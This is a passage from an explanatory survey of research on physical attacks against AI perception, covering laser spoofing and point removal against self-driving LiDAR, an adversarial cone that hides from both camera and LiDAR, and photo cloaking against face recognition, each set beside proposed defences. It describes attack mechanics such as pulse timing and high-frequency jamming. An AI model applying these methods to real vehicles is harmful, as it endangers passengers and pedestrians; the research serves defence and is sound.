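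Sugawara and colleagues suggest blocking lasers with an opaque barrier that sound can travel around. Software could also compare the signals from a device's microphones, since speech reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one, but a beam wide enough to cover the whole device might defeat this check. *Ghost Talk* found that metal shielding and filters reduced radio interference without eliminating it. It also proposed having a cardiac implant send a pacing pulse and check whether it detects another beat too soon afterward. Heart muscle cannot beat again immediately after a beat, so such a signal is probably false.

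The researchers warned manufacturers before publishing, as the car-hacking teams had done. Trippel and colleagues did so through ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial security, and thanked three chip makers and Fitbit for their responsiveness. Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford and others, and agreed on a publication date in November 2019. Neither paper reports that a company fixed a product. A software update can limit PIN guesses, but adding an opaque barrier inside a microphone requires a hardware change.

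### From a false reading to a dangerous vehicle

A false reading endangers a vehicle's passengers only if it changes how the vehicle moves. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They found that earlier surveys rarely traced an error through to a physical effect. The team, from Michigan and Duke, includes Z. Morley Mao.

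The reviewers drew a graph for each attack, showing which errors can cause others and under what conditions. An error in one sensor may disappear when the vehicle combines its data with data from other sensors. The reviewers count an attack's effect as continuous only if it succeeds in at least 90% of frames, but object tracking can fill the gaps when it succeeds less often. Prediction software can also turn a false object at medium distance into an apparent collision nearby. The strength of an attack at the sensor therefore may not show how dangerous it is to the vehicle.

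The reviewers identified 12 overlooked ways to exploit such interactions and tested several in proof-of-concept experiments. Two experts drew each graph independently and settled their differences. The graphs are qualitative, so they can show that a route to a crash exists but not how likely it is. Other researchers in the field considered the method faithful and useful, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a real vehicle. The review excludes vehicles in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, because they lack the separate stages that the graphs follow.

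## Laser spoofing of LiDAR and attacks on combined sensors

Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. An attacker's laser can add false points to this cloud, much as the laser in *Light Commands* added false speech to a microphone's signal. Driving software acts on the objects, such as cars and people, that a learned detector finds in the cloud, so the attacker has to both add false points and make them cause a detection error. Mao's and Fu's groups at Michigan worked on this problem with Chen at Irvine.

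### How a false point gets into the cloud

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and detects the echo. Light travels 0.3 metres in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so an echo that arrives after 100 nanoseconds comes from an object 15 metres away. The Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor in most of the early studies, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles. It fires one of them every 2.3 microseconds and detects echoes for about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for an echo from 100 metres. The sensor rotates as it repeats this cycle, so it scans in every direction around the car.

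The sensor works out a point's direction from the laser it has just fired, and the point's distance from the time the echo takes to return. If an attacker's pulse arrives 40 nanoseconds after a firing, the sensor records a point 6 metres away in that direction. The attacker controls the direction by choosing which firing to follow with a pulse, and the distance by choosing the delay. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

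Equipment that sends back each pulse it receives can only create points farther away than itself, because its reply arrives too late for anything closer. To place a point nearer to the car, the attacker must detect one pulse, predict the next firings from the sensor's regular pattern and time the false echo to match them.

### Why injected points alone did not fool Apollo

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, detect a false obstacle about 5 metres ahead of a car. They aimed a laser at a VLP-16 LiDAR indoors and placed about 100 false points, about 60 of them reliably, in a strip 8 degrees wide. They recorded these points and added them in software to street scans that Baidu had collected in Sunnyvale, California. They did not attack a car on a road.

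The researchers first tried attacks that did not use knowledge of how the detector worked. They replayed recorded groups of points, placed them at 100 different angles around the car, and generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each, 4 to 6 metres ahead. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any test, probably because a real car so close to the sensor returns many more points and covers a much wider angle.

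### Searching among the points a laser can place

Apollo divides the area within 60 metres of the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above, and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and average height. Its neural network takes these numbers as input instead of the raw points. For each cell, it estimates the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, called objectness, and a confidence score called positiveness. Apollo then groups neighbouring cells with an objectness above 0.5 and reports a group as an obstacle if its average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

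Cao and colleagues turned the attack into a minimisation, as the road-sign researchers had done, but restricted it to points their laser could place:

minimise L(x ⊕ t′), where t′ comes from a group of points that the laser can place

Here x is the grid of numbers for the real scan, t′ is the grid for the false points, and ⊕ merges the two. Merging is more complicated than adding a perturbation to a picture. For example, if a cell contains three real points with an average height of 0.1 metres and the attacker adds two at 1.1 metres, the merged cell has five points with an average height of 0.5 metres.

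The loss L adds up the following quantity over all cells:

weight × (1 − positiveness × objectness)

The weight is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle to appear. A cell with a score of 0.1 on both measures adds 0.99 times its weight to the loss, while one with 0.9 on both adds 0.19 times. Lowering the loss therefore makes the network more confident that something is there.

The researchers had the search adjust a recorded group of points as a whole by rotating it around the sensor, moving it closer or farther away, and stretching its height. This kept the false points close to what the laser had physically achieved, but it made the search difficult. The loss had many small dips where a search with short steps got stuck, and it was so flat overall that longer steps often went the wrong way. The team therefore sampled rotations and distances evenly across the target area and started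 a separate search from each combination.

Sampling raised the success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%, averaged over attacks with different numbers of points. With 60 points, the most the laser could place reliably, the rate reached about 75%. Apollo classified every successful fake as a vehicle, although the researchers had not specified that class. The test used 300 scans from one 30-second drive, and the attack was white-box, so the rate may not apply to other roads or software.

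Apollo's design also made the attack easier. Apollo detected one fake made of 20 false points as an obstacle with 283 points, because it included reflections from the road. It summarises the points in a flat grid, which discards much of their height information, so it could not separate the road from an object on it. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground reflections before building the grid.

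### What the simulated car did

The researchers then fed a series of successful fakes to Apollo's simulator. In one scenario, a car travelling at 43 km/h stopped within a second, which could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. In the other, a car waiting at a red light did not move when the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres, and the fake was much closer.

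These results show the software's planned movements, not how a real vehicle would move. The simulator has no physics engine and assumes that the car does exactly what the software plans. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second requires a deceleration of about 1.2 g, which is more than most road cars can manage, so a real car would brake hard but take longer to stop.

### Nearby cars with too few points

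The attack made a detector accept 60 points as a nearby car, although a real one returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Detectors have to recognise some real cars from only a few points, either because the car is far away and fewer beams hit it or because another object blocks most of it from view. Neither reason can explain so few points from a car directly in front of the sensor with nothing in between.

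To test whether detectors take this into account, the team selected 200 cars from KITTI, a public dataset of driving scans. Half were partly hidden and half were more than 30 metres away. The team moved each car's points to 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor and left the space in between empty. Three detectors with different designs, including a newer version of Apollo's, still recognised every car with almost unchanged confidence.

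An attacker can therefore copy the points of a partly hidden car, or compute them from a 3D model of a car, without knowing anything about the detector. Sun and colleagues used at most 200 points within 10 degrees, which their improved laser could produce. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on average, and with more than 60 points its success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors. The team also used the 2019 method to compute 20 fakes that fooled the newer Apollo, but none of them fooled the other two detectors.

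The attack treats the detector as a black box, but the attacker still needs to know the sensor's firing pattern. The team tested it mostly digitally, by inserting the points into recorded scans, and physically produced only two of the patterns, in a laboratory. When they added these two to the recorded scans, the attack succeeded 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the detector.

Retraining the detectors on data that included fake cars helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another. Both detectors also became much worse at finding real cars that were heavily hidden. This makes sense because a fake car and a partly hidden real one can have the same points and differ only in what surrounds them.

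### Two defences that check what blocks the light

The first of the team's two defences, CARLO, checks whether each car that a detector reports blocks the laser beams as a solid object would. Suppose that 2,000 beams point towards a reported car. If the car is real, perhaps 1,900 stop at its surface and 100 pass through its windows, so 5% of the points lie behind it. If it is a fake made of 200 false points, the other 1,800 beams continue to whatever is behind it, so 90% of the points lie behind it.

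Ground reflections and errors in the position of the detector's box make real measurements less clear-cut. For uncertain cases, CARLO runs a slower check that measures how much of the box the beams crossed without hitting anything. The two checks together took about 8.5 milliseconds per car, compared with about 100 milliseconds for the slower check alone.

CARLO lowered the average success rate of the black-box attack to about 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake, and the few real cars among them were at least 40 metres away. CARLO can also work with an existing detector without retraining it.

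The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector. A network first processes the scene as viewed from the sensor, where it is easier to tell which objects hide others, and estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The detector then receives these estimates along with the 3D points. SVF reduced the attack's average success rate to about 2.3%, but it requires retraining and makes the detector slightly less accurate. On cars of moderate difficulty, precision fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for one detector and from 78.6% to 76.6% for the other.

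Sun and colleagues also tried attacks designed to get past the two defences, but these failed. The attacks could only rotate or shift a whole group of points, so a better attack might still succeed. The defences also depend on a laser being unable to produce enough points to imitate a solid surface. The researchers conceded that if an attacker could place about 1,500 suitable points, no detector could tell the fake from a real car.

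### Making real obstacles disappear

Hiding a real obstacle can be more dangerous than creating a false one, because the car may drive into a person rather than brake unnecessarily. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes a removal attack that exploits a filter in the sensor. LiDARs are inaccurate at very short range, so most discard echoes from closer than a minimum distance (1 metre for the VLP-16). In its usual setting, the sensor also keeps only the strongest echo of each pulse. If the attacker sends back an echo that is stronger than the pedestrian's and seems to come from half a metre away, the sensor keeps only the false echo and then discards it as too close, which leaves no point in the pedestrian's direction.

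This attack removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian. The researchers tested it on a moving vehicle, but only at speeds up to 5 km/h and distances up to 10 metres. As with the injection attacks, the attacker must know precisely when the sensor will fire. The attack cannot work in the same way on a sensor that has no minimum distance.

### What newer sensors stop

All these experiments used the VLP-16, which dates from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured attacks on nine LiDARs, six of them from a newer generation. The team, from Irvine and Keio University in Japan, first improved the laser equipment so that it could place more than 6,000 points in a VLP-16's scan, across more than 80 degrees, and arrange them in the shape of a car, a person or a word.

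This far exceeds the 1,500 points that Sun and colleagues gave as the limit of their defences. An attacker with this equipment does not need to exploit a weakness in the detector, because the false car has as many points as a real one. Sato and colleagues warn that defences such as CARLO may therefore fail. However, they could draw a chosen shape on only one of the seven sensors in their injection tests, the VLP-16.

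| Sensor | Feature that interferes with the attack | False points injected | Chosen shape possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
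| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No |

The VLP-32c resists spoofing as a side effect of firing two lasers at the same moment. The attacker's wide beam reaches both receivers, so the false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. The other features exist mainly to keep LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. With random timing, the attacker cannot predict the next firing, and an error of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres. Results differed widely among the four sensors with random timing, which shows that the strength of the randomisation matters. An attacker could not create the shape of a car in the Horizon's data, but could still fill much of its view with false points.

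A sensor with a pulse fingerprint marks its pulses so that it can recognise their echoes. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but the researchers think the sensor sends two pulses and accepts their echoes only if the gap between them is right. A more complex code would be more secure, but it would require more pulses, which could make the laser unsafe for people's eyes unless the manufacturer made each pulse weaker and accepted a shorter range.

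Random timing does not stop every removal attack. In what they call high-frequency removal, Sato and colleagues fired pulses at the sensor faster than it fired its own, so at least one arrived in every listening period. The attacker cannot control where the false points land, but each one replaces a real point, so the object's shape is lost in noise. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars. The team measured its effect on real sensors, then modelled that effect in software to test the detectors.

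Newer sensors therefore make it much harder to fake a convincing car, but an attacker can still hide a real one. The opposite is true of the sign-recognition systems in the commercial cars, where memory makes hiding harder.

### Hitting a sensor at 60 km/h

Until 2025, no one had shown that a laser could stay on a fast car's sensor long enough for an attack to work. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a roadside system that follows its target automatically. Earlier systems used an ordinary camera to find the LiDAR, which worked only within 5 metres in the team's tests. An infrared camera can find the LiDAR from more than 100 metres away because it detects the LiDAR's own laser light.

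The system could aim at a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the researchers give as its braking distance at that speed. A car that first detects an obstacle at that distance has almost no room to stop. The team also injected more than 1,000 false points at this speed.

They also found a way around pulse fingerprints. If an attacker fires fast enough, two of the pulses will sometimes have the right gap by chance, but firing so fast overheats the laser. An attacker who knows when the sensor will scan the target area can fire only then and let the laser cool in between. This allowed a pulse rate more than 25 times higher. The attack removed over 96% of the points in the target area on all three commercial sensors the team tested. Against a moving car, this version worked every time until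 the car was 40 metres away.

In a separate test, the open-source driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle, which failed to detect a mock car in its path and crashed into it. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the software was reacting to a real sensor under attack. But Sato and colleagues ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road, using a VLP-32c, one of the older sensors. They also showed that removal works at high speed, but did not show that it causes a crash at that speed. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

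### Repairing the point cloud and checking the car's position

High-frequency removal leaves points that are close to random noise, so software can recover little from them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier countermeasures still left serious failures, such as missed pedestrians. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform, the sensor's record of how the incoming light varied over time. The sensor normally reduces this record to one or a few distances, which may discard the weaker, genuine echo. The defence therefore needs data that many LiDARs do not output.

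Software that detects an attack without undoing it could still slow the car down. *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on fast-moving cars to detecting such attacks.

LiDAR also helps a vehicle work out where it is. The software compares each scan with earlier ones and infers the vehicle's movement from the shift between them. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injected false points that moved in a coordinated way, which made the software calculate the wrong shift. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features help to align the scans, but this one succeeded there more often. The paper's defence compares the calculated movement with measurements from the vehicle's inertial sensors, and it detected the attack and reduced the error in position. To defeat it, an attacker would have to fool the inertial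 sensors too, perhaps with sound, although the accelerometers that resisted Trippel and colleagues' tones were automotive models.

### An object that both camera and LiDAR miss

The usual defense against all these attacks, which Cao and colleagues recommended in 2019, is to combine several sensors, since a laser that fools a LiDAR may not affect the camera. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in ten, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a hundred. This calculation doesn't hold if an attacker can cause both errors with the same object.

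Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed an object that both camera and LiDAR detectors miss. A sticker changes only an object's colours, which a LiDAR hardly registers. Changing the shape affects both sensors, because it moves the LiDAR's points and alters the shading and outline in the camera's picture. They started from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by about 3 centimetres on average. They simulated what both sensors would record and adjusted the shape until neither detector found the object. The attacker needs to know both detection models in advance.

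The team counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining their final outputs could recover the object. Random dents of a similar size succeeded in only 8% of cases. The table shows how the altered objects performed in different settings.

| Test | What was physical | Altered object missed | Normal object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench and toy car added to recorded street scenes | Only the street scenes | 91–100% of scenes | None |
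| 75 cm cube on a road, LiDAR only | Everything | 107 of 108 frames | 15 of 99 frames |
| Miniature cone on a paper road, camera and LiDAR | Everything, at about one-seventh scale | 18 of 20 positions | 1 of 20 positions |

In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 trials and never hit a normal one. Such a crash would matter if the attacker filled the cone with something heavy or put nails behind it.

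The physical evidence is weaker than one would expect from these numbers. The researchers lost access to their test vehicle early in the project, so the full-size test used only LiDAR and an older version of Apollo. In the miniature test, the sensors were about 45 centimetres from the cone, equivalent to about 3 metres on a real road. The researchers give 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph, so a car would have to detect the cone from farther away than they physically tested with both sensors. The street scenes cover the necessary distances, with success rates above 95% between 5 and 35 metres, but the objects in them were digital.

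The study disproves the general claim that an attacker cannot fool both sensors at once. Combining sensors may still be useful, because the attacker has to do more work and a third sensor, such as radar, might still detect the object. The review *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) treats attacks on combined sensors as an emerging threat.

### What should a car do when its sensors disagree?

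An attack on one sensor may also succeed, depending on what the car does when its sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to make it brake for a car that isn't there. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the reverse is true.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) presents an attack that uses mirrors, without a laser or electronics, to add objects to what a LiDAR sensor detects or remove them from it. Suppose a mirror stands 10 metres ahead of a car, angled at 45 degrees, and reflects the LiDAR's pulse towards a wall 5 metres to the side. The echo returns by the same route, so the sensor measures 15 metres and places the wall straight ahead, behind the mirror. If the mirror instead reflects the pulse towards the open sky, no echo returns, and the sensor records nothing where the mirror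 stands or behind it.

Random timing and pulse fingerprints cannot expose this attack because the echo is the sensor's own pulse. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes another laser-free attack, which uses electromagnetic interference to manipulate the sensor's output, much as *Ghost Talk* injected sound into microphones.

Comparing LiDAR data with a camera image may reveal a false object that does not appear in the image. Such defences rely on the assumption that conflicts between the sensors are rare and indicate an attack, but windows and polished surfaces on an ordinary street can also cause them. A car that ignored every object detected only by its LiDAR would drive safely past such reflections, but at night it might also ignore a pedestrian in dark clothes whom the camera had missed.

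## Altering photos to protect faces from recognition

In 2020 the New York Times reported that the company Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photos from the web, without asking anyone, to build a face recogniser. The people in such photos can't inspect the recogniser or opt out of it, but they can alter the pictures they post. The Chicago group's Fawkes and the Washington group's FoggySight both do this.

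### Five places to interfere with a recogniser

*SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021) sorts the known tools by the stage of face recognition they disrupt. A company first collects photos, then finds and crops the faces in them. It trains or buys a feature extractor, uses it to compute features from photos of people whose names it knows, and stores the features in a reference database. When someone submits a new photo, the system computes its features and looks for the closest entry.

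| Stage | How a tool interferes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collecting photos | Keeps the company from getting usable pictures | Limits on scraping, lasers pointed at cameras |
| 2. Finding and cropping faces | Hides the face from the detector or replaces it | Patterned T-shirts, computer-generated faces |
| 3. Training the feature extractor | Poisons the training photos | Adversarial shortcuts |
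| 4. Building the reference database | Stores the wrong features under a person's name | Fawkes, LowKey, FoggySight |
| 5. Matching a new photo | Alters the new photo or the face in it | Patterned eyeglass frames |

Tools for the fifth stage do little against a street camera unless the person wears the glasses all the time. Poisoning the extractor requires control over much of its training data, which no one person has. At the fourth stage, by contrast, a person only has to change photos she posts herself. Wenger and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 30 proposals they counted included a test against a recognition system in use.

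### What Fawkes computes

In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) assume that a company wants to recognise many people, not one in particular. The company has no access to the user's private photos and learns her face from the ones she posts. Fawkes adds a small perturbation, called a cloak, to each photo before she uploads it.

Ideally, the cloak would move the photo's features as far as possible from the user's real ones. That search is difficult, and it could produce features so extreme that the company would notice them. Fawkes therefore steers each photo towards a picture of someone else:

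minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) while |δ| < ρ

Here x is the user's photo, x_T a photo of the other person, Φ the feature extractor and δ the cloak. Dist is the straight-line distance between two lists of features. The researchers measured the cloak's size, |δ|, with the structural dissimilarity index (DSSIM), which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The limit on this size is ρ, which they mostly set to 0.007, where the change was barely detectable in a full-size colour picture.

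In practice, the program adds a penalty of λ × max(|δ| − ρ, 0) to the distance. With a limit ρ of 0.007, a cloak of size 0.006 adds no penalty, while one of size 0.009 adds 0.002λ. Fawkes therefore penalises only changes above the limit, unlike the road-sign objective, which penalised every change.

The program picks the other person from a public dataset. It measures the distance from each candidate's average features to the nearest of the user's photos and chooses the candidate for whom this distance is largest. If one candidate is 4 and 10 units from a user's two photos and another is 6 and 7 units away, it chooses the second, because 6 is greater than 4. The group later applied the same idea to artists' styles in Glaze.

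### From upload to misidentification

Suppose a feature extractor returns two numbers per face, although real ones typically return 128 or 512. A user, Alice, has ordinary photos with features of about (9, 1). Fawkes chooses Tom, whose features are (1, 9), and cloaks Alice's photos until their features are about (2, 8), though her friends still recognize her in them. A company scrapes the photos and stores (2, 8) under her name in a database that also contains Ben at (7, 4).

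A shop camera then photographs Alice, and the uncloaked photo has features (9, 2). Its distance from Alice's entry is √(7² + 6²) = 9.2 and its distance from Ben's is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so the system reports Ben. This works even if Tom is not in the database, as long as someone in it is closer to Alice's real face than her cloaked photos are. That becomes more likely as the database grows. In one test, protection rose from 68% with two people in the model to over 99% with more than six.

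A system that accepts only matches closer than, say, 2 units would return no match, which protects both Alice and Ben. Without such a cut-off, Ben may be blamed for something Alice did. Wenger and colleagues point out that an innocent person could be arrested this way, and that face recognition already misidentifies people of colour more often.

### Results on the researchers' models and on commercial services

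Shan and colleagues trained four feature extractors, using two datasets and two network designs. When the user and the company used the same extractor, the company's model misidentified every new photo of the user. Cloaks computed on one ordinary extractor worked less well on another, so the researchers retrained the user's extractor on adversarial examples to make it react less to small changes. To change the features of such a "robust" extractor, a cloak has to alter something that other extractors also respond to. Cloaks computed on robust extractors protected the user in 95% to 100% of cases across all combinations of extractors, and in every case when the company trained its model from scratch.

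For the commercial test, the team used 82 photos of one co-author. They uploaded 50 to each service as reference pictures and submitted the other 32, uncloaked, as new ones. The table shows the share of new photos that each service failed to identify.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak from a robust extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
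| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Rekognition result is notable because the service compares pictures directly instead of training a classifier, and Fawkes was not designed to protect against direct comparison. But all the 100% results in the column come from one person's face, so they cannot show how protection varies between people.

The team also tried to defeat its own cloaks. Blurring the photos lowered the recogniser's accuracy on other people by up to 18% but left protection above 98%. A company with a much more robust feature extractor than the user's reduced protection to 64%. A stronger cloak, with a DSSIM above 0.01, restored protection to 100%, but the user would have to know she needed it before posting her photos.

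### When ordinary photos leak

Friends, employers and newspapers post pictures too. If the company in the example also has one uncloaked photo of Alice at (9, 1), the shop camera's picture is 1 unit away, so the system identifies her. Wenger and colleagues cite a case in which Clearview identified someone from a single reference picture that showed the person faintly reflected in a mirror.

Shan and colleagues found that protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's photos were uncloaked. They proposed adding a second account, not visibly linked to the first, with pictures of another person or an invented face. Fawkes alters these pictures so that their features match the user's real ones. A new photo of the user may then match the second account instead. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photos were uncloaked. This result assumes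 the user knows which feature extractor the company uses. When the user could only narrow it down to four candidates, protection averaged above 65%.

In Identity Week's *UChicago researchers develop Fawkes to fool face recognition*, Shan says that Fawkes still works when cloaked images outnumber uncloaked ones, and suggests that people with many old photos online release more cloaked ones. The Fawkes paper's figures don't support this for a user without a second account, who loses most of her protection well before half her photos are uncloaked.

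### Volunteers who post decoys

Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) assume in *FoggySight* that the company already has clean photos of the person who needs protection. Their method therefore relies mainly on volunteers, who alter their own photos so that the features resemble hers, and post them under their own names. The objective is close to that of Fawkes, but x is a volunteer's photo, the target is the protected person's features, and the limit applies to the largest change in any pixel.

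Suppose a company has five photos of Alice and volunteers add 15 decoys under 15 different names. If a search returns the ten closest pictures and the decoys are evenly mixed with the real photos, only two or three will be of Alice. The searcher can't tell which name is right. The volunteers have to share the work, because if one of them supplied most of the decoys, the search would point to that person.

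The researchers tested the scheme with 19 people and 50 photos of each. When all decoys imitated the same photo of the protected person, the closest match was still her 80% to 90% of the time. When each decoy imitated a randomly chosen photo of her, this fell to about 20%. Pushing her pictures out of a longer list of results took the fewest decoys when they imitated the average of her photos.

If the volunteers know the company's model, they need two to four times as many decoys as clean photos. They did not know Azure's model. Even with 36 times as many decoys as clean photos and a limit on the changes more than 12 times as high, Azure still identified people correctly in just under 10% of cases. At that ratio, a person with 20 scraped photos would need 720 visibly altered pictures from other people. Evtimov and colleagues recommend the scheme for creating plausible deniability but say it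 is "absolutely not sufficient" for people who must not be found.

### The company moves second

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach because a user cannot change a photo once a company has scraped it, but the company can keep replacing its model. The cloak on that photo therefore has to defeat every model anyone builds for as long as the user still resembles the photo.

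Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that cloaking tools and face recognisers cannot enter an arms race, in which each side answers the other's last move. If a better version of Fawkes is released next year, a face recognition company can ignore the new photos and apply its improved model to the old ones, because a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 still works when they are 30. The company could even use only photos from before the first cloaking tool. The researchers also worry that cloaks do harm, because a cautious person who would otherwise have posted nothing may post photos believing they are safe.

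The argument applies to poisoning, but not to every alteration. Someone who wears patterned glasses in front of a camera does so after the company has chosen its model, so she can adapt to it.

### Training on the tool's own output

To test the argument, the researchers used photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they cloaked all of one celebrity's photos in the company's database, and the system had to identify uncloaked photos of that person by finding the closest match. They repeated this with 20 different people. They cloaked the photos with two versions of Fawkes and with LowKey, a similar tool from another group.

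Their first experiment gave the company access to the cloaking tools, which anyone could use. The company ran them on photos of 265 of the celebrities and trained its extractor to give each person's cloaked and uncloaked photos the same identity. Before this training, the extractor misidentified protected users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, it misidentified protected users no more often than the average person, even when they were not among the 265. This is easier than making a road-sign classifier robust, because a sticker's designer can respond to the new classifier, while the cloaks on Alice's old photos are fixed.

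The company can also find out who is using a cloak. A detector trained on photos of 25 people identified 99.8% of the cloaked photos of 20 others, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. The company could then discard the cloaked photos and keep any uncloaked ones. The researchers add that police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

A secret setting that differed for each user might stop a company from using the public tool to train its recognition system to overcome the alterations. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), version 1.0 added some randomness to its choice of models, but the retrained extractor defeated that version too.

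Evtimov and colleagues had thought companies were unlikely to use robust models at scale, because such models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by combining two models. Their system runs the most accurate model first and uses the robust one only if the first model's confidence is low, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary photos. The combination was at least as accurate as the best single model and still resisted the cloaks.

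### Waiting for a better model

In the second experiment, a company that knew nothing about cloaks switched to another extractor. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the extractor its designers had targeted. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors in 100% of cases on its own target and worked against several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, a face recogniser from March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but did much worse against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces. The adapted model made errors on 16% of protected photos, compared with about 8% of ordinary ones.

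The first of these results is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect transfer that Shan and colleagues had reported. The matching method may explain part of the difference. In most of the Chicago tests, Shan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the features, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that such classifiers are easier to poison than a search for the closest match.

Updating the tool did not protect earlier users either. When half of a person's photos carried the original cloak and half carried the version 1.0 cloak, the extractor that version 1.0 alone had fooled every time made errors in only 6% of cases. By then people had downloaded the original tool more than 500,000 times.

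The dates weaken the claim that these failures show the effect of waiting. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, so a company could have used either without waiting. A separate test on ordinary objects is better evidence about the effect of time. The researchers computed perturbations against four leading classifiers of 2015, which reduced how often the right label was among the top five guesses from 93% to zero. On the same altered pictures, a classifier from the end of 2015 scored 36%, the best from 2018 scored 79%, and one from 2020 scored 86%. One model from 2019 scored only 61%, but a company could choose the best model available.

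The face experiments used celebrity photos that were already cropped and aligned, which may have helped the company. They also assumed that the user had cloaked every photo, which favoured her because a single uncloaked photo was enough to break the protection.

### What the Chicago group conceded

The Fawkes paper had already acknowledged that a later method might expose photos cloaked today, and said its designers were "under no illusion" that the system was future-proof. Zhao was more hopeful. He told UChicago CS, the department's news site, that he expected countermeasures in the short term but thought such tools would play a significant role in the long term. In another UChicago CS article, Wenger spoke of wanting to "give people some power that they didn't have before".

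In their systematisation, Wenger and colleagues accept most of the objection. They write that no existing tool protects people against recognisers that keep improving, and that a company with a cloaked photo can try to break the cloak as often as it likes. They still call the fourth stage promising in the long run, provided that a tool can corrupt every photo of a person, from every source. That condition is very hard to meet, because it includes photos that strangers take and those that companies already hold.

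They suggest looking for cloaks with mathematical guarantees, or putting more effort into the first stage, where a tool does not have to mislead a neural network. They also think online platforms could protect people better than individuals can protect themselves, because a platform can both limit scraping and alter photos of someone that other users have posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation will help. The two positions are compatible, but the Chicago group's case for individual cloaking now depends on temporary protection. A cloak may work for a while against a company that uses an older extractor and never trains on the tools' output, but users cannot tell whether they face such a company.

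The newest recognisers in these experiments date from 2021, so the figures do not measure how well the tools work against recognisers from 2025 or 2026. But photos cloaked with the tested versions can hardly be better protected now than they were in the experiments, because MagFace and CLIP are public, and a company whose latest recogniser is fooled by an old cloak can go back to an earlier one that isn't.

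## Glaze: altering artworks to block imitation of an artist's style

In 2022 Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, wrote to the Chicago lab about Fawkes. She had found the tool while looking for a way to protect photos of herself on her website, and she asked whether it could protect her drawings too. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025) tells how her email led to Glaze, a program that alters artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Zhao did not understand the request at first, and he recalls in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* that he thought, "Why does art need protection?"

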